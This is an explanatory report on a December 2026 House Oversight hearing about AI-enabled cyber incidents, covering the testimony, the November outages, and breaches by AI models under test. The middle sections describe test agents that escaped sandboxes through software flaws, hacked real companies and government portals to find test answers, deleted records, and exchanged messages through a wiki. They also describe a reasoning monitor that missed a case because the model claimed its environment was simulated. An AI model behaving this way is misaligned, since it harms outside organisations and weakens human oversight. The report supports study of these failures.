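# "Defend, Detect, Disclose": the House Oversight hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents, 2 December 2026

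## The hearing: who held it, who testified and what divided them

On 2 December 2026, two subcommittees of the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held a joint hearing entitled "Defend, Detect, Disclose: Responding to AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents". An AI-enabled cyber incident is a breach or disruption of computer systems in which artificial intelligence played a material part, whether or not a person directed it. One of the hosts deals with cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation, and the other with economic growth, energy policy and regulatory affairs. According to the committee's official notice, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), the members met at 1 pm in room 2154 of the Rayburn House Office Building.

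The hearing followed a series of break-ins by AI models themselves. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the AI developers whose frontier models (the most capable at a given time) had carried out hacks in the previous six months. Four witnesses advised the members on how to respond to such hacks and to several other computer problems.

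### Three kinds of event

The discussion took in three kinds of event, and a rule written for one of them may do nothing about another.

In an AI-assisted attack, a person or group uses AI to try to break into a system or damage it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives an example from February 2026 in its report *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). An attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into poorly protected devices.

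An AI agent is a system that can work through a complex task by itself and make decisions as conditions change. In an agentic hack, an agent breaks into a computer system in pursuit of its task, without any human asking it to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, in this way during a test in July 2026.

An outage is a failure of a computer service, whether or not an attacker caused it. The outages that hit American companies and government agencies in November 2026 showed no sign of an attacker. Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, cited one recent outage alongside three cyber incidents to illustrate the state of cybersecurity.

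The word "agentic" can mislead here because criminals use agents too. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. That case belongs with the AI-assisted attacks because people intended it. Human intent separates the two kinds, however much of the work the machine does alone. An outage is an AI-enabled cyber incident only if AI played a material part in it, so an ordinary network fault falls outside the hearing's title.

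There is still a decent case for discussing all of this in one hearing, because a hospital whose computers have stopped working faces much the same problem whatever the cause. The cause matters more in law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers, makes criminal liability depend on intent, and Johnson points out that in many of the reported agentic hacks no human requested or suggested a break-in.

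A few other terms recur in the testimony. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder into software, and a patch is the update that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health care and finance, whose failure would seriously harm the country. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber defence agency, helps to protect it.

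### What an oversight hearing can do

In an oversight hearing, members of a congressional committee examine how a law, an agency or an industry is working, rather than a particular bill. They question witnesses in public, normally under oath, and the answers enter an official record that members can later use to support a bill, a demand to an agency or a formal investigation. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the record of a House Homeland Security Committee hearing held a year before this one. In it, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said oversight helps ensure that security "keeps pace with adoption" and that risks are addressed before they cause serious harm.

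A hearing cannot change the law, fine a company or decide who must pay for a break-in, and nobody has to accept an invitation to testify. By early September 2026, senators of both parties had sent OpenAI questions about the Hugging Face breach (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents at the end of that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). A committee can respond to a refusal with a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, but in practice the majority party decides when to issue one.

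The Oversight Committee can investigate almost anything, but other House committees write most of the relevant laws. Homeland Security has jurisdiction over CISA, Energy and Commerce over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Judiciary over the criminal law on hacking. Even if a witness had persuaded every member at the hearing, most legislation would still have had to go through those other committees.

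### The members

Both subcommittee chairs, Nancy Mace of South Carolina (cybersecurity) and Eric Burlison of Missouri (economic growth and regulation), were Republicans. Each gave opening remarks, according to news releases carried by Targeted News Service. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Mace suggested private organisations might have to lead in strengthening safeguards. Burlison listed existing laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers, and wanted to hear where they fall short before Congress writes new ones. He also doubted the use of a regulation that takes two or three years to develop, because the technology may look entirely different by the time the rule takes effect.

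Shontel Brown of Ohio, a Democrat, is vice ranking member of Mace's subcommittee, the deputy to the minority party's senior member. In *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026), she called for stronger federal oversight and cybersecurity measures for AI. Maxwell Frost of Florida, also a Democrat, criticised the AI developers directly. He said a company that builds models capable of such breaches must secure the systems it runs and cannot claim that its models are too strong to control if it leaves gaps in its own defences.

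At an earlier gathering of lawmakers on AI, where he was the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, Frost spoke hopefully of the technology's power to cure diseases and help the economy. But he also said there that he had no faith that Congress would put "common sense guardrails in place", and pictured a house on fire ten years later, according to an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat. Burlison and Frost both think Congress works too slowly. Burlison sees this as a reason for care, since a late rule will be a bad fit, while Frost sees it as a reason to start now.

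On related matters, Burlison asked for better federal privacy protection, and Brown wanted answers about President Trump's involvement in the affair surrounding the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

### The witnesses

Nick Leiserson is president of the Center for Advancing Cybersecurity at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. He previously worked in the White House Office of the National Cyber Director. The institute runs projects on ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays), on defending schools, and on what it calls "cyber-poor" operators of services that lives depend on. His main request followed from that work. He asked the government to carry out the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), under which CISA must require incident reports by regulation, and to stand in for organisations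 that cannot afford to defend themselves.

Sam Rubin is senior vice president of consulting and threat intelligence at Unit 42, the part of the security company Palo Alto Networks that investigates attacks and helps victims recover. He asked that network defenders get AI tools that can find and contain attacks autonomously, because data now arrive too fast for humans to handle alone. Palo Alto Networks sells such tools, which is a reason to check his advice against other evidence. But its business also gives Unit 42 a closer view of real attacks than most policy groups have.

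Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that works to create conditions in which new technologies can flourish. House records show he also testified for the institute at an earlier hearing. He urged Congress to have agencies apply existing laws, chiefly Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

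Morgan Plummer is vice president of policy design and delivery at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for rules on AI. He asked Congress to require AI developers to check their strongest models for dangerous hacking abilities before releasing them, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and let independent evaluators test their models or safeguards.

None of the four witnesses worked for an AI developer. The members heard a good deal about how OpenAI and its competitors run their tests but could not question anyone from those companies at the hearing.

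### What divided them

The news reports by Johnson and White both describe a split over whether new laws were needed. Plummer and the Democrats wanted binding rules for AI developers, while Chilson and the Republicans wanted regulators to make more use of existing laws. Each report gives a fair account of one side. Johnson leads with the Democrats' promise of investigations and regulation, and White leads with the suggestion that current legislation may be enough.

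Plummer and Chilson would both make AI developers answerable, but Plummer would tell them in advance what they have to do, while Chilson would mostly judge their conduct afterwards by general standards. Chilson said that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", and that the law can hold the people who run such tests responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. He also left room for a new and clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks from frontier AI, in case current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe.

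Leiserson and Rubin were largely answering a different question, about how to support the organisations being attacked. These organisations need help and better tools whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign government or a stray AI agent from a test in California. Leiserson's request also falls outside the dispute over old and new law, because CIRCIA became law in 2022 and he wanted its implementation completed.

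Party only roughly predicts opinion outside the hearing room as well. Hawley told the Senate hearing in September that a company whose AI causes damage should have to make it right. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

### Why December mattered

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, a month before the hearing, and take control in January 2027. Johnson reports that a backlash against AI was prominent in the campaign across the political spectrum, and that House Democrats used the hearing to announce a more adversarial approach to the industry.

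The change of majority matters more than anything said at the hearing. The majority party chairs committees and subcommittees, and the chairs choose the subjects of hearings and most of the witnesses. Mace and Burlison were presiding in the last weeks of Republican control, and the Democrats questioning the witnesses could expect to run the next such hearing. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January also lapse and have to start again, including the proposals on AI developers that members were then preparing.

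Democrats will find it easier to investigate than to legislate, because a committee can issue a subpoena without the president's approval. Passing a law would take President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and Smalley describes his White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI.

### The run of hearings

Congress had been at this subject for a year. The main hearings on AI and cybersecurity from December 2025 were these:

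- 17 December 2025: two House Homeland Security subcommittees heard Anthropic, Google and two other witnesses on AI, quantum computing and cloud services.
- 4 June 2026: the Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee took up frontier models and AI coding tools, as the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026) records.
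- 22 July 2026: a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee discussed AI and cybersecurity alongside drones, rural broadband and robocalls, according to *AI, Cybersecurity, and the Expanding Threat Landscape*.
- 30 September 2026: a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks".
- 2 December 2026: the two House Oversight subcommittees held "Defend, Detect, Disclose".
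- 10 December 2026: the House Homeland Security cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled a hearing on encryption and readiness for a major incident.

The danger under discussion changed after June, when the worry was mostly about enemies with good tools. At a hearing that month, transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Ogles asked his colleagues to imagine a Chinese state hacker with a model that finds unknown flaws faster than any human team. Sandra Joyce of Google said her company had found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a working method of attack on an unknown flaw. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, said Anthropic had disclosed some 1,500 vulnerabilities with the help of its model Mythos, only 6% of which had a fix.

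The Hugging Face incident followed in July. By the end of September, senators were asking about American companies' own test runs and about agents that no adversary had deployed. Both concerns carried over into the December hearing.

The witness list for the House Homeland Security Committee's 10 December hearing, *Not If, But When*, includes people from the industrial security company Dragos, the security company Armadin, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition and the AI Now Institute. No AI developer is on that list either.

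## Break-ins by AI models under test: the Hugging Face incident and others

Before releasing a frontier model, an AI developer usually tests how well it can hack. The testers put the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet and the developer's other systems, and give it something to attack. In 2026, several models under test reached the internet anyway and broke into the computers of real organisations.

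### The Hugging Face incident

In early July OpenAI was running models through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks and ran them without the filters that block such activity in its products.

On 8 July agents running on the prototype reached the internet by exploiting a vulnerability in software that supported the test. More agents followed, and they looked for the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, because it seemed a likely place to find solutions to ExploitGym. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had any aim beyond doing well on the test.

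OpenAI described the extent of the break-in in a technical report published in late August. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines. The prototype did most of this. About 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

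Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort real alarms from noise. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and finished in hours what would normally take days. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then, the company had reported it to law enforcement but still did not know whose model was responsible.

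OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally, as the company's first statement said, but the technical report dates the discovery to 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed it publicly the next day.

The known harm was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, though in mid-July it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The agents also got into one account on each of four other online services, using one account to relay traffic and another to store data. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*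 adds that they reached an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

Johnson, reporting on the hearing for CyberScoop, attributes the Hugging Face break-in to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the attribution to Anthropic appears to be a mistake. OpenAI said both models were its own, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, names the same two. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in as OpenAI's and reports three others, which Anthropic found after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its own records. Anthropic did not name the victims, but the two it had reached by then had noticed nothing, so neither was Hugging Face, which had just announced a break-in. Any victim it had not reached is also unlikely to be Hugging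 Face, which would have been easy to contact. Johnson may have confused the two companies' disclosures, which came nine days apart.

### The other break-ins

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases. In all three, the instructions given to its model, Claude, described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the machine was online.

The worst of these incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. Anthropic first reported that the model had stolen credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

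In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the third case, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped. The later assessment also disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

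Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional target again had a real company's name, and that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model took no information.

Meta said less. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it admitted that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. The third party remains unnamed. Shepparton News reports that unnamed sources gave The Information the model's name, Muse Spark 1.1. But two days after Meta's statement, a letter to the company published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) treated the name as part of Meta's own disclosure.

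OpenAI's models also broke into two Australian government services in June, though neither agent had been given a hacking task. One got into a Medicare statistics portal while researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The other agent extracted unpublished fire statistics from a parks service in New South Wales.

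Two other events are harder to classify. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents exchanged messages on the site and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

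The table compares how long the main disclosures took. Most of the dates come from the developers, but those for Google come from Sabin's report and those for the government services come from Australian officials' statements.

| Break-in (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Detected it itself, by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
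| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI: New South Wales fire data | June | Not stated | 1 October | 2 October |
| Anthropic: first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | Not stated | After 31 August |
| Meta: one organisation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
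| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Not stated | 18 September |

Johnson places the hacks in the six months before the hearing. That fits the disclosures, but several of the break-ins were older.

Some of the delay in disclosure came from late detection. Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed since April. Google's delay is harder to excuse. The testing company involved said it had notified the developers in late July, yet Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

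In Australia, OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August and told the government on 10 September through a public inbox, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company admitted it should have done more to notify the government promptly.

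### Did the models overwhelm the controls?

Johnson reports that Chilson and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, attribute the hacks partly to developers deliberately lowering the models' guardrails for the tests. Some other accounts describe these events as AI going "rogue" or overpowering its controls.

The developers openly say that they lowered the models' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic want to know the most a model can do, and they would learn little about that from a model that refuses to hack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also stresses the removal of safeguards. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic later checked its own cases against the hacking filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, and found that the filters would have blocked the first three.

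Testing a model without these filters is reasonable if the sandbox contains it. But removing them left the sandbox as the main safeguard, and it failed in quite different ways at OpenAI and elsewhere.

The tests behind the Anthropic, Google and Meta break-ins all involved one outside company, Irregular, which builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. An internet connection that should have been closed was open, so the models did not have to break through a barrier to get online. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind the Gemini case and those at other developers. Much of the failure lay in Irregular's set-up, so these were not three independent cases of developers losing control of their models.

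Responsibility for the open connection is less clear. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding with Irregular and said it was approaching the fixes as though the fault were entirely its own. A source told Axios that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on the testing procedures.

"Overwhelmed" is a fairer word for OpenAI's case. The sandbox was meant to keep the agents in, and they got out through a zero-day in the supporting software. A routine check of the settings would probably not have found it. But the technical report also lists a good many warnings:

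- On 8 May an agent with an accidentally impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through the same supporting software to reach the internet. It failed.
- By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an OpenAI team had seen some of the forbidden internet access. Agents were also leaving messages for one another, and some had used Hugging Face credentials that other people had left exposed online.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
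- On 5 July, after the supporting software had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and added restrictions.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day, through a different flaw.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message exchange or grasp its significance. But people at OpenAI had seen agents get past the controls weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and they continued the tests with filters off.

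### The models' own behaviour

Lowered guardrails and open connections explain why nothing stopped the models, but not why they attacked outsiders. Anthropic changed its mind about why the models did this.

In July, Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model act as its developer intends. Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and it repeatedly said so in its written reasoning. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

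The later assessment is much less reassuring. Anthropic re-ran the models from particular points in the original records, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether they would act differently. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had given permission.

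Anthropic now thinks the models reason in a biased way, explaining away evidence that a system is real, and are reckless in pursuing a task. It also regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

Newer models still take harmful actions, but less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures need careful interpretation because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

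Training may be part of the cause. Models learn by earning rewards on practice tasks, and some tasks are so badly built that cheating earns the reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. When Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single root cause.

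The Australian break-ins are further evidence that the problem goes beyond hacking tests, because an agent looking up medicine spending has no instruction to attack anything. The UK case also supports this conclusion, since nobody had left a connection open by accident.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concludes from both companies' cases that the models stayed focused on their assigned tests, and Anthropic's longer investigation reached the same conclusion. The victims were in the way or had something useful, so the break-ins can be explained without assuming that the models had plans of their own.

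METR and Chilson are right that lowered guardrails were part of the cause. The sandboxes also failed, independently of the guardrails, and the models were too ready to exploit any opening they found.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. It also tightened controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research. In its August plan, OpenAI promised stronger isolation for tests, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central process for handling incidents. It reported the vulnerabilities to the maker of the supporting software and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised the collaboration.

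Others wanted more information sooner. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account in late July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI published alongside it, and described heavy pressure on OpenAI to explain itself. On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the Australian break-ins and for its handling of them.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. By the end of August it had restarted them with a monitor that can block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a person. It also asked every outside organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should cut off the internet by default, check that the sandbox is sealed, and make sure the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look outside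 the test environment. They should also tell the model what it may not touch. The old instructions had set no such limits and had told Claude, falsely, that it had no internet access.

A test by Anthropic suggests that monitoring alone will not be enough. The company tried new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event. They caught the other cases but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated and the monitor also treated this as true.

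Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular said it had fixed all the known problems on its side. In its August statement, Meta said only that it was investigating.

OpenAI and Anthropic both arranged for METR to examine the break-ins, and OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week review in which METR could see records from outside the period of the break-ins and employees could share confidential information. The wider access matters because Anthropic's first search had missed the January case.

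## Nick Leiserson's testimony: three cyber incidents and a technology outage

Nick Leiserson's testimony was largely about how organisations such as hospitals and water companies are supposed to cope with AI-enabled cyber incidents. AI developers can tighten their tests, but these organisations have no say in how those tests run, or in what criminals and foreign governments do with similar technology.

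The Institute for Security and Technology's summary of Leiserson's testimony does not name the three cyber incidents and the outage that he cited. Hacks and outages were both widely reported in the weeks before the hearing, so matching his examples to particular headlines would be guesswork. According to the summary, he told members that, more than at any time in his career, "we need Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions" and to help Americans through "the coming storm".

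A series of outages two weeks before the hearing had made it hard to distinguish outages from cyber incidents. Several lawmakers thought AI and cybersecurity had a lot to do with the failures, even without an attacker.

### The outages of 11 to 17 November

The most visible failure was a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which led to a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off. The Associated Press called it the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, November 2026). That period goes back to the attacks of September 2001. The FAA had lifted the order by 14 November.

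Microsoft 365, a package of email and office programs, failed in the same week. Its email program, Outlook, was down for a day, according to James Lindsay, who interviewed the cybersecurity scholar Adam Segal for *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast published on the day of the hearing. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, also had an outage. *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* (CBS News, 2026) mentions trouble at several banking institutions. The Associated Press's list also included Apple.

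The National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal communications network. This was perhaps the government's most awkward failure of the week, because the NSA helps protect the country's most sensitive computer systems.

Lindsay added United Airlines, Delta and the hotel company Marriott to the list of businesses whose operations were interrupted. The trouble continued past 17 November, and the insurer Allstate's website had been down for nearly a week when he recorded the podcast.

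Reports of hacks at the FBI, the CIA, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Air Force were circulating at the same time, but Segal treated those as a separate matter. He thought some of the intruders were after data or secrets, and had so far seen no sign that anyone was trying to disable critical infrastructure.

### What officials said on 18 November

The House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on threats to the country on 18 November, the day after the worst week ended. The witnesses were Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; and Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI. All three repeatedly said there was still no evidence linking cyberattacks to the outages, as Starks reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). They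 had also seen no sign of adversaries attacking in the time organisations needed to install their patches.

*Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the officials tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, had already said on 17 November that his agency had found nothing to suggest malicious activity behind the ground stop, according to *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026).

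"No evidence so far" is a weaker claim than a finding that no attack took place, especially within days of the events. Segal pointed out that it usually takes days or weeks to work out who was behind a hack and what they wanted. The administration had also cut its own cyber defence agency, which gave it an obvious reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

Still, the officials were probably right. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, had no political reason to protect the administration, and they too blamed the pace of patching more than hacking. Government officials were still giving the same account two weeks later, when the Council on Foreign Relations published its podcast.

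The argument at the hearing was about whether the outages were related. Clayton called them "unrelated". James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, answered that they were "not coincidences" and were connected to cybersecurity, because attacks were increasing rapidly and everyone was "frantically patching systems".

Both men could be right. Clayton's word rules out a chain reaction or a single attacker, but not a shared pressure that made all the failures more likely. He described something like this when he told the committee that the rate of patching and upgrading was increasing, which he attributed to advances in computing and applications. Neither he nor the other witnesses said that AI had found the flaws that people were patching.

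Warner was much more explicit. He said AI was identifying vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed, which put companies and agencies under enormous pressure to patch them immediately, "often all at once".

### How a discovered flaw can lead to an outage

The link between AI and the outages is indirect, and it has several steps.

1. **AI finds more flaws.** GAO notes that defenders can use generative AI to detect vulnerabilities in source code. Fixes were already lagging far behind in June, when Jack Cable told a House hearing about the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed. In November researchers also found major bugs in PHP and Java, two programming languages that a great deal of business and government software depends on.
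2. **Each disclosure starts a race.** Attackers read the same announcements as defenders. A patch can even help them, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Segal said that AI also lets people turn a vulnerability into a working attack faster and on a larger scale, so an organisation that waits a month to patch is taking a bigger risk than it used to.
3. **Organisations hurry.** A careful IT department tries a patch on a copy of the system, installs it on a few machines, watches them for a while, and then does the rest at a quiet hour. It cannot do this properly for dozens of urgent patches in the same week. If staff install several together and something fails, they also have to work out which one was responsible, and the outage lasts longer.
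4. **Something old breaks.** A program written twenty years ago may rely on exactly the behaviour that a patch changes, and the person who knew this may have retired. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems that nobody designed for current threats.
5. **The failure spreads.** Thousands of organisations use the same few suppliers. When Outlook goes down, customers who have not touched their own computers lose their email.

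AI does nothing wrong at any point in this sequence. It finds a real flaw, and somebody fixes it for good reason.

The last three steps also happen without AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. In January 2023 the FAA halted departures across the country after contractors accidentally deleted files while working on a database. An outage that follows an update is therefore poor evidence that AI had any part in it. Showing that AI was involved requires tracing the update to a flaw and the flaw to an AI model.

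### Which outages fit the explanation

Nobody has publicly traced most of the November outages back that far. The table lists what officials, companies and Segal have said about the main ones.

| Outage | Stated or suggested cause | Link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's classified network | Clayton attributed it to patching of such flaws | Supported by a named official |
| Microsoft 365 | Microsoft said it did not stem from AI; Segal thought it looked like the patching of a vulnerability | Conjecture |
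| FAA ground stop | A network fault; Segal thought it looked like some type of update | Conjecture |
| JPMorgan Chase | Segal said only that many of the company outages came from patching | Conjecture |
| Apple | Nothing specific | Conjecture |

The case is strongest for the NSA. The Associated Press (November 2026) reports the attribution from Clayton, who oversees the agency as director of national intelligence and should know. But his attribution is not a technical account of which patch failed or how.

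Microsoft's denial and Segal's suggestion may both be true. If an engineer botched a patch for a flaw that an AI model had found, the company could honestly say that AI did not cause the outage. It is also possible that the patch had nothing to do with AI, or that Segal, who said only how things seemed, was mistaken.

In the aviation case, investigators would also have to show that the FAA's network fault came from a security patch and that AI had found the flaw being patched. Most updates add features or replace old equipment and have nothing to do with security.

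Starks also cites a Washington Sun report that industry and government officials had told lawmakers in briefings that patching in response to AI-discovered vulnerabilities had caused the outages. Their account would carry considerable weight if they had seen the operators' own records. But the report relays second-hand what unnamed people said, and it concerns the outages as a group. The "consensus" in Starks's headline was forming mainly among politicians and officials.

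The officials' phrase "routine maintenance" is also weak evidence against the theory. Warner described organisations patching in an emergency, whereas routine maintenance would have happened anyway. Perhaps the witnesses wanted a calming phrase, or perhaps some of the outages were ordinary and drew attention because they came in the same week as a ground stop.

The operators could settle much of this, because each knows or can find out what it changed shortly before its system failed, why it made the change, and who reported the flaw. Congress could ask the FAA, the NSA and the companies for those records, and would learn more from them than from further general testimony about AI.

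The answers would also help establish whether AI contributed enough to these outages for them to fit the hearing's title. Finding the flaw that a badly installed patch was meant to fix is a rather small role, and if it counts, a large share of future maintenance failures will count too.

### What Leiserson asked for

White reports that Leiserson asked the government to carry out CIRCIA because, without it, incidents in the private sector "might be reported in some soda straw way", meaning that the government would get a narrow glimpse of each one and never see the whole picture. He also asked the government to "stand in" for organisations without the resources to respond.

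The Fragile Foundations Sprint, a project of his institute, deals with the disruption that AI may cause "cyber-poor" operators, such as small water utilities and rural hospitals.

The argument for public help is fairly strong for organisations like these. When a water utility fails, its customers suffer, even though they had no say in its security budget and cannot switch to another supplier. A small town also cannot hire a security team able to match a foreign intelligence service. Most towns provide a fire service for much the same reason, rather than expecting each household to put out its own fires.

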